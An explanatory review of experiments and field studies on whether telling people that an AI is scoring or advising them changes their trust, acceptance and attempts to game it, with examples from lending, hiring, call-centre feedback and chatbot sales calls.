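# Does telling people that an AI is deciding change how they trust it or game it?

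## What does it mean to tell people that an AI is deciding?

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, rank and judge people. Lenders use it to estimate who will repay, employers to screen job applicants, platforms to rate sellers and drivers, and child-welfare agencies to choose which families to investigate. The person being assessed is the decision subject, and the organisation using the AI is the deployer. In many cases the law now requires deployers to tell decision subjects about the AI.

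Telling people that an AI is deciding may change how they feel about the decision and whether they accept it. It may also change what they do beforehand, since people who know that a machine is measuring them have a reason to think about what it measures. Psychologists have mostly studied the feelings, while computer scientists and economic theorists have mostly studied the behaviour. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "disclosure" or "trust".

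### What a lender can tell an applicant

A woman applies online for a home loan, and the lender tells her only that an AI will assess her application. Telling her what will assess it, but not the criteria, is source disclosure. She may trust the decision less, or more. The evidence is mixed on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when an algorithm's is at least as good. She may also describe herself differently on the form, guided only by lay beliefs, which are her own assumptions, right or wrong, about what an AI looks for.

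The lender may also list the data that the system uses. The applicant can then check those records for mistakes, but she does not know which of them affect the decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, showed one group of participants every input available to a lending algorithm, including some that played no part in its decisions. An applicant who tried to improve everything on such a list would waste some of her effort.

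The applicant begins to learn what to change only with rule disclosure, in which the lender tells her which features count and how much. Even then there may be gaps. A ranking of features by importance doesn't show the direction of each effect, such as whether a longer loan term helps or hurts, or any thresholds. The lender can fill those gaps by publishing the exact rule, for instance that it accepts applicants whose income exceeds a stated figure. Or it can explain her refusal with a counterfactual, which names a small change to her application that would have led to approval.

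Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, added several of these steps cumulatively. They trained a model on past home-loan applications and showed 397 participants cases in which it had refused the applicant. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. A second group also saw the eleven factors behind the decision, such as income, loan amount and credit history. A third saw those factors ranked, from credit history at the top to gender at the bottom, and a fourth saw all of this plus three counterfactuals. Across the four groups, the average rating of the system's trustworthiness on a five-point scale rose from 3.01 to 3.10, 3.43 and 3.51. Ratings of whether people had enough information to judge the process rose more, from 2.71 to 3.68.

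The increase from 3.01 to 3.10 was not statistically significant, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were. Everyone except participants in the barest condition learned that a machine had made the decision, so the increase could reflect that knowledge, the list of factors, or both. The experiment is better evidence about explaining an automated decision than about revealing that it is automated.

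Deployers can also release information that applicants can't use to game the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that disclosure is not binary. A deployer can reveal where its training data came from, what outcome the system predicts, the source code, or the error rates for different social groups, and can reveal each to the public, to an auditor or to nobody. Error rates help outsiders judge whether the system is any good, but an applicant can't use them to raise her own score. Knowing only that an AI made a judgment doesn't tell people whether to rely on it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, likewise treats information about performance as a separate form of transparency.

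### Three meanings of trust

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) quotes Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) measured trust in automated loan decisions by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the automated decision system."

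Reliance means acting on a judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that higher trust does not necessarily bring more reliance. The two can even move in opposite directions. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited human teaching staff with more expertise than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was socially easier to approach.

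A loan applicant has little opportunity to rely on the AI in this sense, because the lender acts on its output whatever she thinks of it. She can still choose whether to apply, hand over data, or appeal a refusal. Irlenbusch notes that experimenters often use such behaviour as a proxy for trust, and warns that it is informative only when considered alongside the incentives and alternatives people face. An applicant may distrust the AI and apply anyway because she expects a human loan officer to be more biased, or because no other lender will accept her. Similarly, an appeal may express distrust of the system or confidence that the lender will correct a mistake.

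Much research on disclosure studies people who take advice from an AI or read text it has written, rather than people an AI is deciding about. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) attached correct and incorrect source labels to short pieces of financial advice and asked participants how far they would trust and follow them. Correct labels helped modestly, but incorrect ones made participants worse at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. People reading financial advice can ignore it, and nobody is scoring them, so they have no reason to present themselves differently. These findings may apply to a loan applicant's attitude towards a lender's AI, but they are a poor guide to how she will fill in the application form.

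### Gaming, improvement and error correction

If the lender discloses its rule, the applicant may raise her score by gaming or by improvement. She is gaming if she changes what the system measures without changing the quality it is meant to measure. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives the example of a borrower who changes how she spends across her credit cards but is no more likely to repay a loan. It is improvement if she pays off overdue debts and so becomes better able to repay.

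She may also correct an error. In one of the cases that Belton and colleagues constructed, the algorithm rejected an applicant because its data contained a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had. Getting such an entry deleted raises the score to its correct level. Cofone and Strandburg use the idea more broadly, to cover any strategic response that turns a mistaken refusal into a deserved approval. A reliable borrower with hardly any credit history might take out a card to create a record. The lender's decision then becomes more accurate, even though her ability to repay stays the same. This can look like gaming, but Cofone and Strandburg reserve that word for behaviour that wins an undeserved result.

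From the lender's side, these responses are hard to tell apart at the time. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) puts the difficulty in one line of algebra:

*z* = *x* + *a*⁺ + *a*⁻

Here *z* is the feature that the deployer observes, *x* is the person's true attribute, *a*⁺ is her effort at improvement and *a*⁻ is her effort at gaming. Both kinds of effort raise *z* by the same amount, but only *a*⁺ changes *x*. Under the model's assumptions, a unit of gaming is also easier than a unit of improvement, so someone who cares only about passing this one test will game it. The lender finds out later, when the borrower does not repay.

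This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Once people's rewards depend on a measure, they act on the measure itself, and it tends to become a worse guide to what it used to track. The strength of this tendency depends on the rule that ties rewards to the measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object to treating all effort to raise a feature as gaming, and show that a deployer's choice of rule affects which kind of effort people find worthwhile.

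There are also limits on who can game what. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, had already argued that the opportunities are narrow even under substantial disclosure. Their later article sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure seriously raises the risk:

- the measured features are loose enough stand-ins for what the deployer cares about;
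- the disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change;
- changing them is worth the manipulation cost, meaning what a person must spend to shift a feature away from its natural level;
- the change raises the score without making the person more deserving of it, or bringing the score closer to the truth.

The credit-card example could meet all four conditions, but an applicant's age does not meet the second. Source disclosure alone doesn't identify any characteristic, so anyone who tries to game the decision based on it is guessing.

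### The two-by-two design

When a deployer replaces human assessors with an AI and says so, people receive different judgments and also believe something different about where those judgments come from. The deployment effect is the change that comes from using the AI, whatever people believe. The disclosure effect is the change that comes from knowing about the AI, with its use held fixed. An ordinary trial that compares an openly announced AI with an openly announced human measures the sum of the two effects.

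Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of AI-written feedback from the effect of telling people that an AI wrote it. They studied a large Asian financial company's call centre, where employees phoned borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans. Every day each employee received an email that listed mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or an experienced manager wrote the feedback after reviewing five calls. The email attributed it to either the AI or a manager, regardless of who had written it. The company randomly assigned 265 recent recruits to the four combinations for a month. The managers did not know which label their feedback would carry, so they could not put less work into feedback that would be attributed to the AI.

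The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency. Each figure is the group's average for the month before plus its gain during the month, both of which Tong and colleagues report.

| | Email names a manager | Email names the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |

The deployment effect is the difference down a column, and the disclosure effect is the difference across a row. Pooling the groups, Tong and colleagues found that employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's, and that employees who believed an AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had. An ordinary trial would have included only the two truthfully labelled groups, which collected 11,212 with the AI's feedback and 10,489 with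 a manager's. It would have shown a gain of about 7%, understating the value of the AI's feedback and missing the harm done by the label.

These employees were somewhere between advice-takers and decision subjects. The AI evaluated their calls, but the human resources department still made all decisions about promotion and dismissal. A loan applicant has more at stake in a single judgment and does not get a month of coaching.

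The design also requires the researcher to mislead people, as the company misled about half of these employees. Experimental economists generally rule this out, and Irlenbusch includes studies from neighbouring fields only if they avoid deception. A more honest alternative is to use the AI for everyone and tell only some of them. This still keeps the AI's use constant, but telling the others nothing gives a less clear comparison than telling them a human is deciding, because they may suspect an AI anyway.

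### Vignettes, paid experiments and field experiments

A vignette describes a situation and asks people how they would react. In the loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, participants read about a stranger who was refused a loan. Vignettes are cheap and let researchers vary one sentence at a time, so they work well for finding out which information changes an opinion. They cannot show that anyone would withdraw an application or lodge an appeal. The financial-advice study reports the same limitation, since it measured intended trust and no one made an actual financial decision.

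In a paid experiment, people's choices affect what they earn, so they have a reason to think and the researcher can measure something other than opinions. Belton and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five credit decisions, and paid them for correct answers. Among those who saw only the list of data, 72% felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision, and the group judged 82% of the cases correctly. Among those who also saw which features counted and the exact rule, confidence was 4 percentage points higher and accuracy was 7 points lower.

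Showing people the rule did the most harm when the rule itself was faulty. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant after failing to count an income of £280,000. About half of the participants who saw the data list challenged this refusal, compared with roughly three in ten of those who could read the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. The fuller explanation would have looked better if the experiment had used only a questionnaire. No participant actually lost a loan. Everyone also knew that an algorithm had helped to decide, so the experiment measures the effect of rule disclosure but not source disclosure.

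Field experiments offer the best evidence that disclosure changes what people do, because they record behaviour with real consequences in places where people already work, borrow or apply for jobs. But as Irlenbusch cautions, the size of the effect may depend on the population, organisation and task. The call-centre recruits were 20 years old on average and about three months into the job, so the 5.4% figure from that setting can't be used to predict how mortgage applicants would respond. Researchers also can't always tell from field data why behaviour changed. The company's records showed that collections were lower under the AI label, but Tong and colleagues had to survey employees about their trust in the feedback and their fear of losing their jobs to find out why.

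## Do people trust a decision less when they learn that an AI made it?

People often trust a decision less when they learn that an AI made it. But people who have never seen an algorithm make a mistake are sometimes more willing to rely on it than on a person, and for years experiments on forecasting and advice seemed to contradict each other. There is less research on people being judged by an algorithm, but most of it finds that they trust the algorithm less than a human who reaches the same decision.

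### The founding experiments

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. The experts were sceptical, and decades later many people still preferred human forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference and tested one possible cause.

In the first of the five studies, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They read eight facts about each past business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Most participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw how far off their own predictions were, or the model's, or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether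 their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more cases, which paid $1 for each prediction close to the truth.

Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. In a later task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study.

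Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged just over 3 among participants who had not seen its predictions and about 2.5 among those who had. Participants made larger mistakes than the model, but seeing those mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in their own forecasts.

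Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The measure was how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read advice that he weighed 163 pounds. The advice was an average of many earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either other people or an algorithm. The average weight on advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, was 0.30 when it was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 149 in the first case and 152 in the second.

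People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attractiveness result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice. Seventy US national security professionals, however, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the same algorithmic advice.

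The two papers are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly evenly split. People seem to start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm, then lose that trust quickly after seeing it make a mistake.

The papers also differ in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were choosing between the model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without a practice round, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own judgment. Some of the apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself or a wish to stay in charge. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused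 both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them.

A loan applicant's alternative to the AI is a loan officer, not her own judgment. The closest parallel is the last of the 2015 studies, in which people chose between the model and another participant. There too, people were less likely to choose the model after seeing its mistakes.

People also avoid an algorithm more after an obvious mistake than after one that is just as large but harder to spot. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman in 2026, reports this result from four experiments, which tested both a predictive model and a large language model. The obvious mistakes were ones that even a novice could confidently recognise. Participants also avoided another person who made an obvious mistake, much as they avoided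 the algorithm, which suggests that people may be less biased against machines than the 2015 results imply. If an algorithm rejects a loan applicant because it has overlooked most of her income, anyone can see the mistake, and a loan officer would be unlikely to make it.

### What the pooled evidence shows

By the early 2020s, researchers had enough experiments on both sides to combine them. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual.

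The pooled results fit this. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (*d*), a fairly small effect. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50, conventionally a medium-sized effect. The figures below, from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, break the results down further and leave out eight outliers. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI, and the last column gives the range in which the results of about four in five comparable new studies should fall.

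| How people see the task | Average effect (*d*) | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row may be the most relevant to lending and hiring. An applicant can accept that a computer is better at predicting defaults and still want someone to consider why she missed two payments. The ranges are wide, however, so a deployer can't tell from a decision's row how its own applicants will react. The supplement also includes a test of a popular alternative theory, that people accept machines for logical tasks and want humans for emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated how much logic and emotion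 93 kinds of decision involved, but their ratings did not significantly predict where people would prefer AI.

The articles in this meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they mostly describe people who had never used a modern chatbot. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found only a small overall reluctance to accept AI, which was shrinking over time. People may still react strongly in particular settings, because preferences for and against AI partly cancel out in the average. But if reluctance is declining, the figure of 0.50 may overstate how reluctant people are now.

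The answer also depends on people's role in the experiment. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. People who had to decide generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter felt remote from their own lives. A loan applicant fits neither group, but she has a lot at stake, and in this analysis higher stakes went with a stronger preference for humans. Vignettes that ask people about a stranger's loan may therefore underestimate how much applicants mind an AI deciding.

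Surveys give the most one-sided results. In a study published in October 2025, researchers asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country chose the human. A short description of the human's expertise increased that majority by 3 percentage points, while a short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11 points.

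These majorities may be consistent with the small average reluctance that Li and colleagues found, because when people must choose one or the other, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Among respondents with good past experiences of algorithms, the preference for humans reversed once they had read about the data.

### Identical decisions under different labels

People who say in a survey that they trust an algorithm less may be guessing that it will make worse decisions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) ruled this out in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* by attaching different labels to identical loan assessments, which isolates the effect of disclosure.

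In the experiment, 179 online participants in the United States saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, along with a prediction of how likely each was to repay. Half of the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half that a statistical model had. After each case they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Eight of the ten had, but the predictions had wrongly marked four of those eight as bad risks. Some participants saw these mistakes made about two men and two women, while the rest saw all four made about women.

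By the end, participants rated the model as less accurate than the analyst (*d* = −0.27), less fair (−0.33) and harder to understand (−0.41), and they were less willing to see their own bank use it (−0.53). The two received almost the same ratings before the first mistake, and the ratings diverged only afterwards, as one would expect from the 2015 forecasting studies.

Mistakes that fell only on women widened the gap between participants' opinions of the model and the analyst. After the first mistake in that condition, opinions of the model dropped significantly further than opinions of the analyst on every question, including fairness (*d* = −0.43). When mistakes were spread evenly, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, but with only about 45 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Overall, participants rated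 an analyst who was biased against women about as highly as an unbiased model.

Their written comments showed the same pattern. A quarter of the comments that the researchers could classify praised the analyst, against 6% for the model. Two people described the analyst as fair after watching the analyst wrongly mark down women but no men.

Other research suggests that this also happens outside lending. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions about employment and unemployment. They saw the algorithms as less fair, more prone to error and less transparent, but not consistently as more biased. Non-Hispanic white respondents penalised algorithms more than minority respondents did on fairness, error and transparency.

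Mok and colleagues' participants had no loan at stake. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues instead asked people to imagine themselves as job applicants. In four studies, participants rated recruitment by an algorithm as less fair than recruitment by a human, whether or not an algorithm helped the human. This suggests that people object more to the absence of a human decision-maker than to the use of software.

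People who expect a human to treat them badly can prefer to be judged by an algorithm. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Pethig and Kroenung in which women were more likely to choose evaluation by an algorithm when the alternative was a male evaluator, partly because they thought the algorithm was more objective. In another experiment, by Fumagalli and colleagues, high-performing workers tended to prefer algorithmic recruitment because they considered it more meritocratic. How applicants expect a human to treat them, compared with an AI, may help explain why telling them about AI has reduced job applications in some experiments and increased women's completion rates in another.

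### When a human overrides the score

Many organizations that use AI have a human make the final decision and present this as a safeguard. Whether it reassures people may depend on what they think the human did. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied people who learn their own score after someone has used it to make a decision about them.

In their example, a manager hires a job applicant, then tells him that an algorithm had predicted he would perform poorly and that she knew this when she made the offer. Their experiment paid participants so that they would act on their real preferences. Participants' behaviour shifted towards the scores they were told about, even though the scores were wrong.

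Bauer and Gill give two explanations, both involving what the applicant believes others expect of him. The score may work as an anchor, a first reference point that lowers his idea of acceptable performance. He may also have an excuse, because the manager knew the forecast and hired him anyway, so he can tell himself that she will accept mediocre work.

When the decision-maker overrode the score, people's behaviour moved towards it only if it had come from an algorithm rather than a human expert. Bauer and Gill trace the difference to people's beliefs about why the decision-maker had overruled the score, and call it a possible case of "second-order algorithm aversion". The term may refer to a belief about other people's aversion to algorithms. If a manager hires someone despite a colleague's low opinion of him, the new employee may conclude that she sees promise in him. If the low score came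 from an algorithm, he may conclude only that she has a low opinion of algorithms, and feel less obliged to prove her right.

### Does explaining the rule restore trust?

If people distrust an algorithm because they don't know how it works, then disclosing its rules should help. Sometimes it does, as in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, where participants' trust rose as they learned more about why the company had refused a loan.

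But most people would find the reasons given in that experiment sensible. Irlenbusch reports that Schmidt and colleagues got the opposite result in 2020, when they asked people to classify film reviews with an algorithm's help. Highlighting the keywords the algorithm had relied on, or showing how confident it was, could reduce trust when the algorithm's reasoning looked strange. A model can predict well from features that make little intuitive sense, and an explanation draws attention to them.

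An explanation may also fail because it doesn't address people's reasons for resisting the algorithm. In hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, which Irlenbusch also summarises, explaining how an algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Managers failed to hand decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their skill at recruiting, and they delegated more after receiving feedback on their mistakes. Learning the algorithm's weights would not correct that overconfidence or reassure an applicant who doubts the employer's motives.

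Mok and colleagues' participants rated the model as harder to understand than the analyst, although they had the same information about both. People apparently assume that they can follow a human's reasoning even when nobody has explained it. If so, complaints that an algorithm is opaque are partly a reaction to the AI label, and a deployer can't expect an explanation to eliminate those complaints.

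Other measures have worked better on average. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small overall benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest benefit, 0.55 standard deviations, for example by telling them how many others had found it useful or describing the task in more objective terms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) showed that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can also help.

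Describing the same task as more objective makes people more willing to accept an algorithm but doesn't improve the algorithm, so a lender with a poor model could use this technique as easily as a lender with a good one. An honest explanation that lowers trust in a bad rule helps the applicant more, even though it would count as a failure on a questionnaire. Evidence about accuracy is a better basis for trust, and Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which aversion declined as people received feedback on how well the algorithm performed. Applicants rarely get such feedback, because each sees only one decision and those who are refused never find out whether they would have repaid.

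### Mistake or reasonable objection?

The subtitle of the 2015 paper states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms", and "erroneously" is a fair description of those experiments. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and had nothing else at stake, so those who rejected the more accurate model could expect to earn less.

A lender gains when its predictions improve on average, but any one applicant may gain or lose. Someone with an unusual history may reasonably think that a model trained on typical borrowers will misjudge her, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than a loan officer would. She may be wrong to prefer the loan officer, but the model's better average accuracy doesn't prove that she is.

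She may also care about how the lender treats her, whatever it decides. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that people feel less respected when an algorithm evaluates them than when a human does. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how biased the evaluation seemed, but the difference in perceived bias disappeared after they controlled for disrespect. People could therefore still feel disrespected by a system that had no bias. Irlenbusch warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since it can rest on principles such as dignity and personal agency.

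People also have reason to be cautious about an AI's decision because nobody may be held responsible for it. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues that Irlenbusch describes, people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less for a bad result, and delegating to another person brought no comparable leniency. Hüholt and Szech found that participants delegated moral choices more often to an AI than to another human, even though the choices had real consequences for charity. These findings give some support to a loan applicant who suspects that nobody will answer for an automated refusal. She is still guessing about her particular lender, because some banks may offer a proper appeal against an AI's decision and others may not offer one even against a loan officer's.

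However, concern for fairness can't easily explain why Mok and colleagues' participants rated a biased analyst about as well as an unbiased model. A bank can apply the same biased model to every applicant, while a biased analyst sees only some of them. That could justify more alarm about the model, but not calling the analyst fair.

The objection that being judged by a machine is degrading also has limits. The women in Pethig and Kroenung's study were more willing to choose the algorithm when the other evaluator was a man, which suggests that they were comparing the treatment they expected from each. If they had found being judged by a machine degrading in itself, they should have minded it whoever the alternative was. People like them can welcome the news that an AI will decide, but whether they should depends on how that AI actually treats them.

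## What has disclosure done in real markets and workplaces?

When companies told people that an AI was involved, some hung up the phone, learned less from feedback or lost interest in a job, while others became more likely to finish an application. But in several of the best-known field experiments, the AI only talks to people and makes no decisions about them, so the results apply less directly to people being scored by an AI.

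### Sales and dispatch calls

The largest loss comes from an early experiment on sales calls, reported in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). A financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with good repayment records to offer them another loan. It randomly assigned each customer to a human seller or a voice chatbot. The chatbot either never identified itself as a chatbot or did so at one of three points in the call.

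A chatbot that never said it was a chatbot sold as well as the company's proficient staff and four times as well as its inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start of the call, sales fell by 79.7%, roughly to the level of the inexperienced staff.

Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that more than 56% of customers hung up after this announcement. Hang-ups can't explain the whole drop in sales, because sales would have fallen by only about 56% if everyone who stayed on the line had bought as usual. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although customers who weren't told spoke to the same chatbot.

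These customers had not asked for the call and lost little by ending it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT by several years, and customers who already had experience with AI reacted less strongly, so the same announcement might cost a company less today.

Truck drivers, who need the loads that dispatchers offer them, reacted much more mildly. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers. The chatbot described a load, asked whether the driver could take it and promised someone would discuss the price later. It first introduced itself to some drivers as an AI.

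That introduction reduced the response rate by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 74%. The share of drivers willing to take the load was 0.8 points higher, a difference well within chance. The drivers who dropped out would probably have turned the load down anyway. Irlenbusch's survey also reports a significant decline in willingness, but the full results in Xu and colleagues' online appendix show none.

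Xu and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot could win drivers back by sounding more human. In some calls it used interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "uh". When it used both without identifying itself, the response rate was 7.3 points higher than for the plain chatbot. When it used both and identified itself, the response rate was about the same as for the plain chatbot that didn't identify itself, but willingness to take the load was 15 points higher.

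Human-like speech raised the response rate enough to offset the loss from disclosure, but disclosure still reduced responses. Among the human-sounding chatbots, the one that identified itself had a response rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the one that didn't. Disclosure cut the odds of a response (the ratio of drivers who responded to drivers who did not) by about half with either kind of speech. The percentage-point drop was only about half the original loss because nearly everyone responded to the human-sounding chatbot, which left less room for a difference.

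A driver also can't tell from an "uh" whether the platform will offer a fair price. Irlenbusch warns that such cues can create false confidence. They may also make the disclosure less clear. In the sample recordings, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI and moments later as "the dispatcher", so some drivers may not have understood what they were talking to.

### Feedback at work

In the call-centre experiment by Tong and colleagues, employees collected more debt when an AI wrote their feedback, but less when they were told that an AI had written it, whether or not it had. The company's records also show how much feedback employees received and how much they learned from it, so the experiment gives a fuller account of why disclosure can do harm.

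| Who wrote the feedback, and whom the email named | Mistakes listed per email | Mistakes corrected by week four | Gain in daily collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, named as AI | 23.5 | 14.1 | 1,811 |
| AI, named as a manager | 24.5 | 18.4 | 2,317 |
| Manager, named as AI | 11.0 | 5.3 | 380 |
| Manager, named as a manager | 10.7 | 6.3 | 910 |

The last column compares each group's average during the experiment with its average in the month before, in local currency. A correction is a mistake that appeared in the feedback in the first week but not in the fourth.

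The AI found more than twice as many mistakes as the managers did in the same number of calls, and it suggested more ways to fix each one. This helps explain the deployment effect. But the figures for corrections may exaggerate the AI's advantage, because a reviewer that lists more mistakes in the first week leaves more for employees to correct.

That problem does not affect comparisons between labels. Employees who were told that the AI's feedback came from an AI corrected 23% fewer mistakes than those who were told it came from a manager. The feedback emails were about equally detailed in both groups, so the disclosure effect came from what employees did with the feedback.

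Labeling feedback as the AI's reduced employees' improvement by about the same amount whoever had written it, 506 a day for the AI's feedback and 530 for the managers'. That reduction was more than half of the improvement from the managers' feedback, but only about a fifth of the improvement from the AI's better feedback.

Tong and colleagues' 5.4% disclosure effect is a simple comparison of averages. When they adjust for employees' earlier performance and background in a regression, the loss is slightly smaller, at just under 5%. They estimate that disclosure cancelled 43–48% of the value of the AI's feedback, but the regression suggests 37%, since disclosure lowered daily performance by 528 and the AI's feedback raised it by 1,420.

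A survey after the experiment suggests that the harm came mainly from fear of job loss. Employees trusted feedback slightly less when they believed an AI had written it. But whatever the label, they trusted feedback much more when an AI had actually written it, so they could evidently recognise good advice. The label had a much clearer effect on their fear that AI would replace them. The label and employees' backgrounds together explained 52% of the variation in that fear, but only 7% of the variation in trust.

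Tong and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive because they could not randomly assign trust or fear. They also describe the fear as a bias, since the company was using the AI to help employees rather than replace them. But the employees could not be sure this would last, and Tong and colleagues cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI.

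The disclosure effect was largest among the newest recruits. Those who had worked there for up to three months collected roughly 800 less per day under the AI label, while those who had worked there for at least four months showed no clear loss. Tong and colleagues suggest that established employees feel safer because they have more support within the company. But each group was small, and people who stay in a job with high turnover may differ from those who leave.

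Tong and colleagues suggest that companies give AI feedback to experienced staff and human feedback to newcomers, though they acknowledge that one group might think it was getting worse training. They also propose that managers pass on the AI's feedback in person. A manager could do this and still tell staff that the AI wrote it.

### Job applicants

Potential applicants can respond to disclosure by not applying. Keppeler (2024), in *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, ran an experiment with 2,000 people and a public organisation that approached possible recruits. According to Irlenbusch's summary, candidates were less interested in a job when they learned that the employer had used AI to identify them. They may have found the approach less personal, or disliked what it suggested about the employer. They weren't avoiding a bad score, because the AI had already picked them out.

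Women applying for technology jobs reacted in the opposite way. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments in this male-dominated sector. According to Irlenbusch, telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them raised women's completion rate by about 30 percentage points relative to men's, closing the gap between them. This figure doesn't show how many more people applied overall.

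Women expected less bias from the AI than from a human evaluator. Avery and colleagues' results partly supported this expectation, because human evaluators scored women lower than men when they could see applicants' names. The difference disappeared when names were hidden or when evaluators could see the AI's scores. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, caution that applicants may have been responding to more than the AI itself, such as what its use suggested about the organisation.

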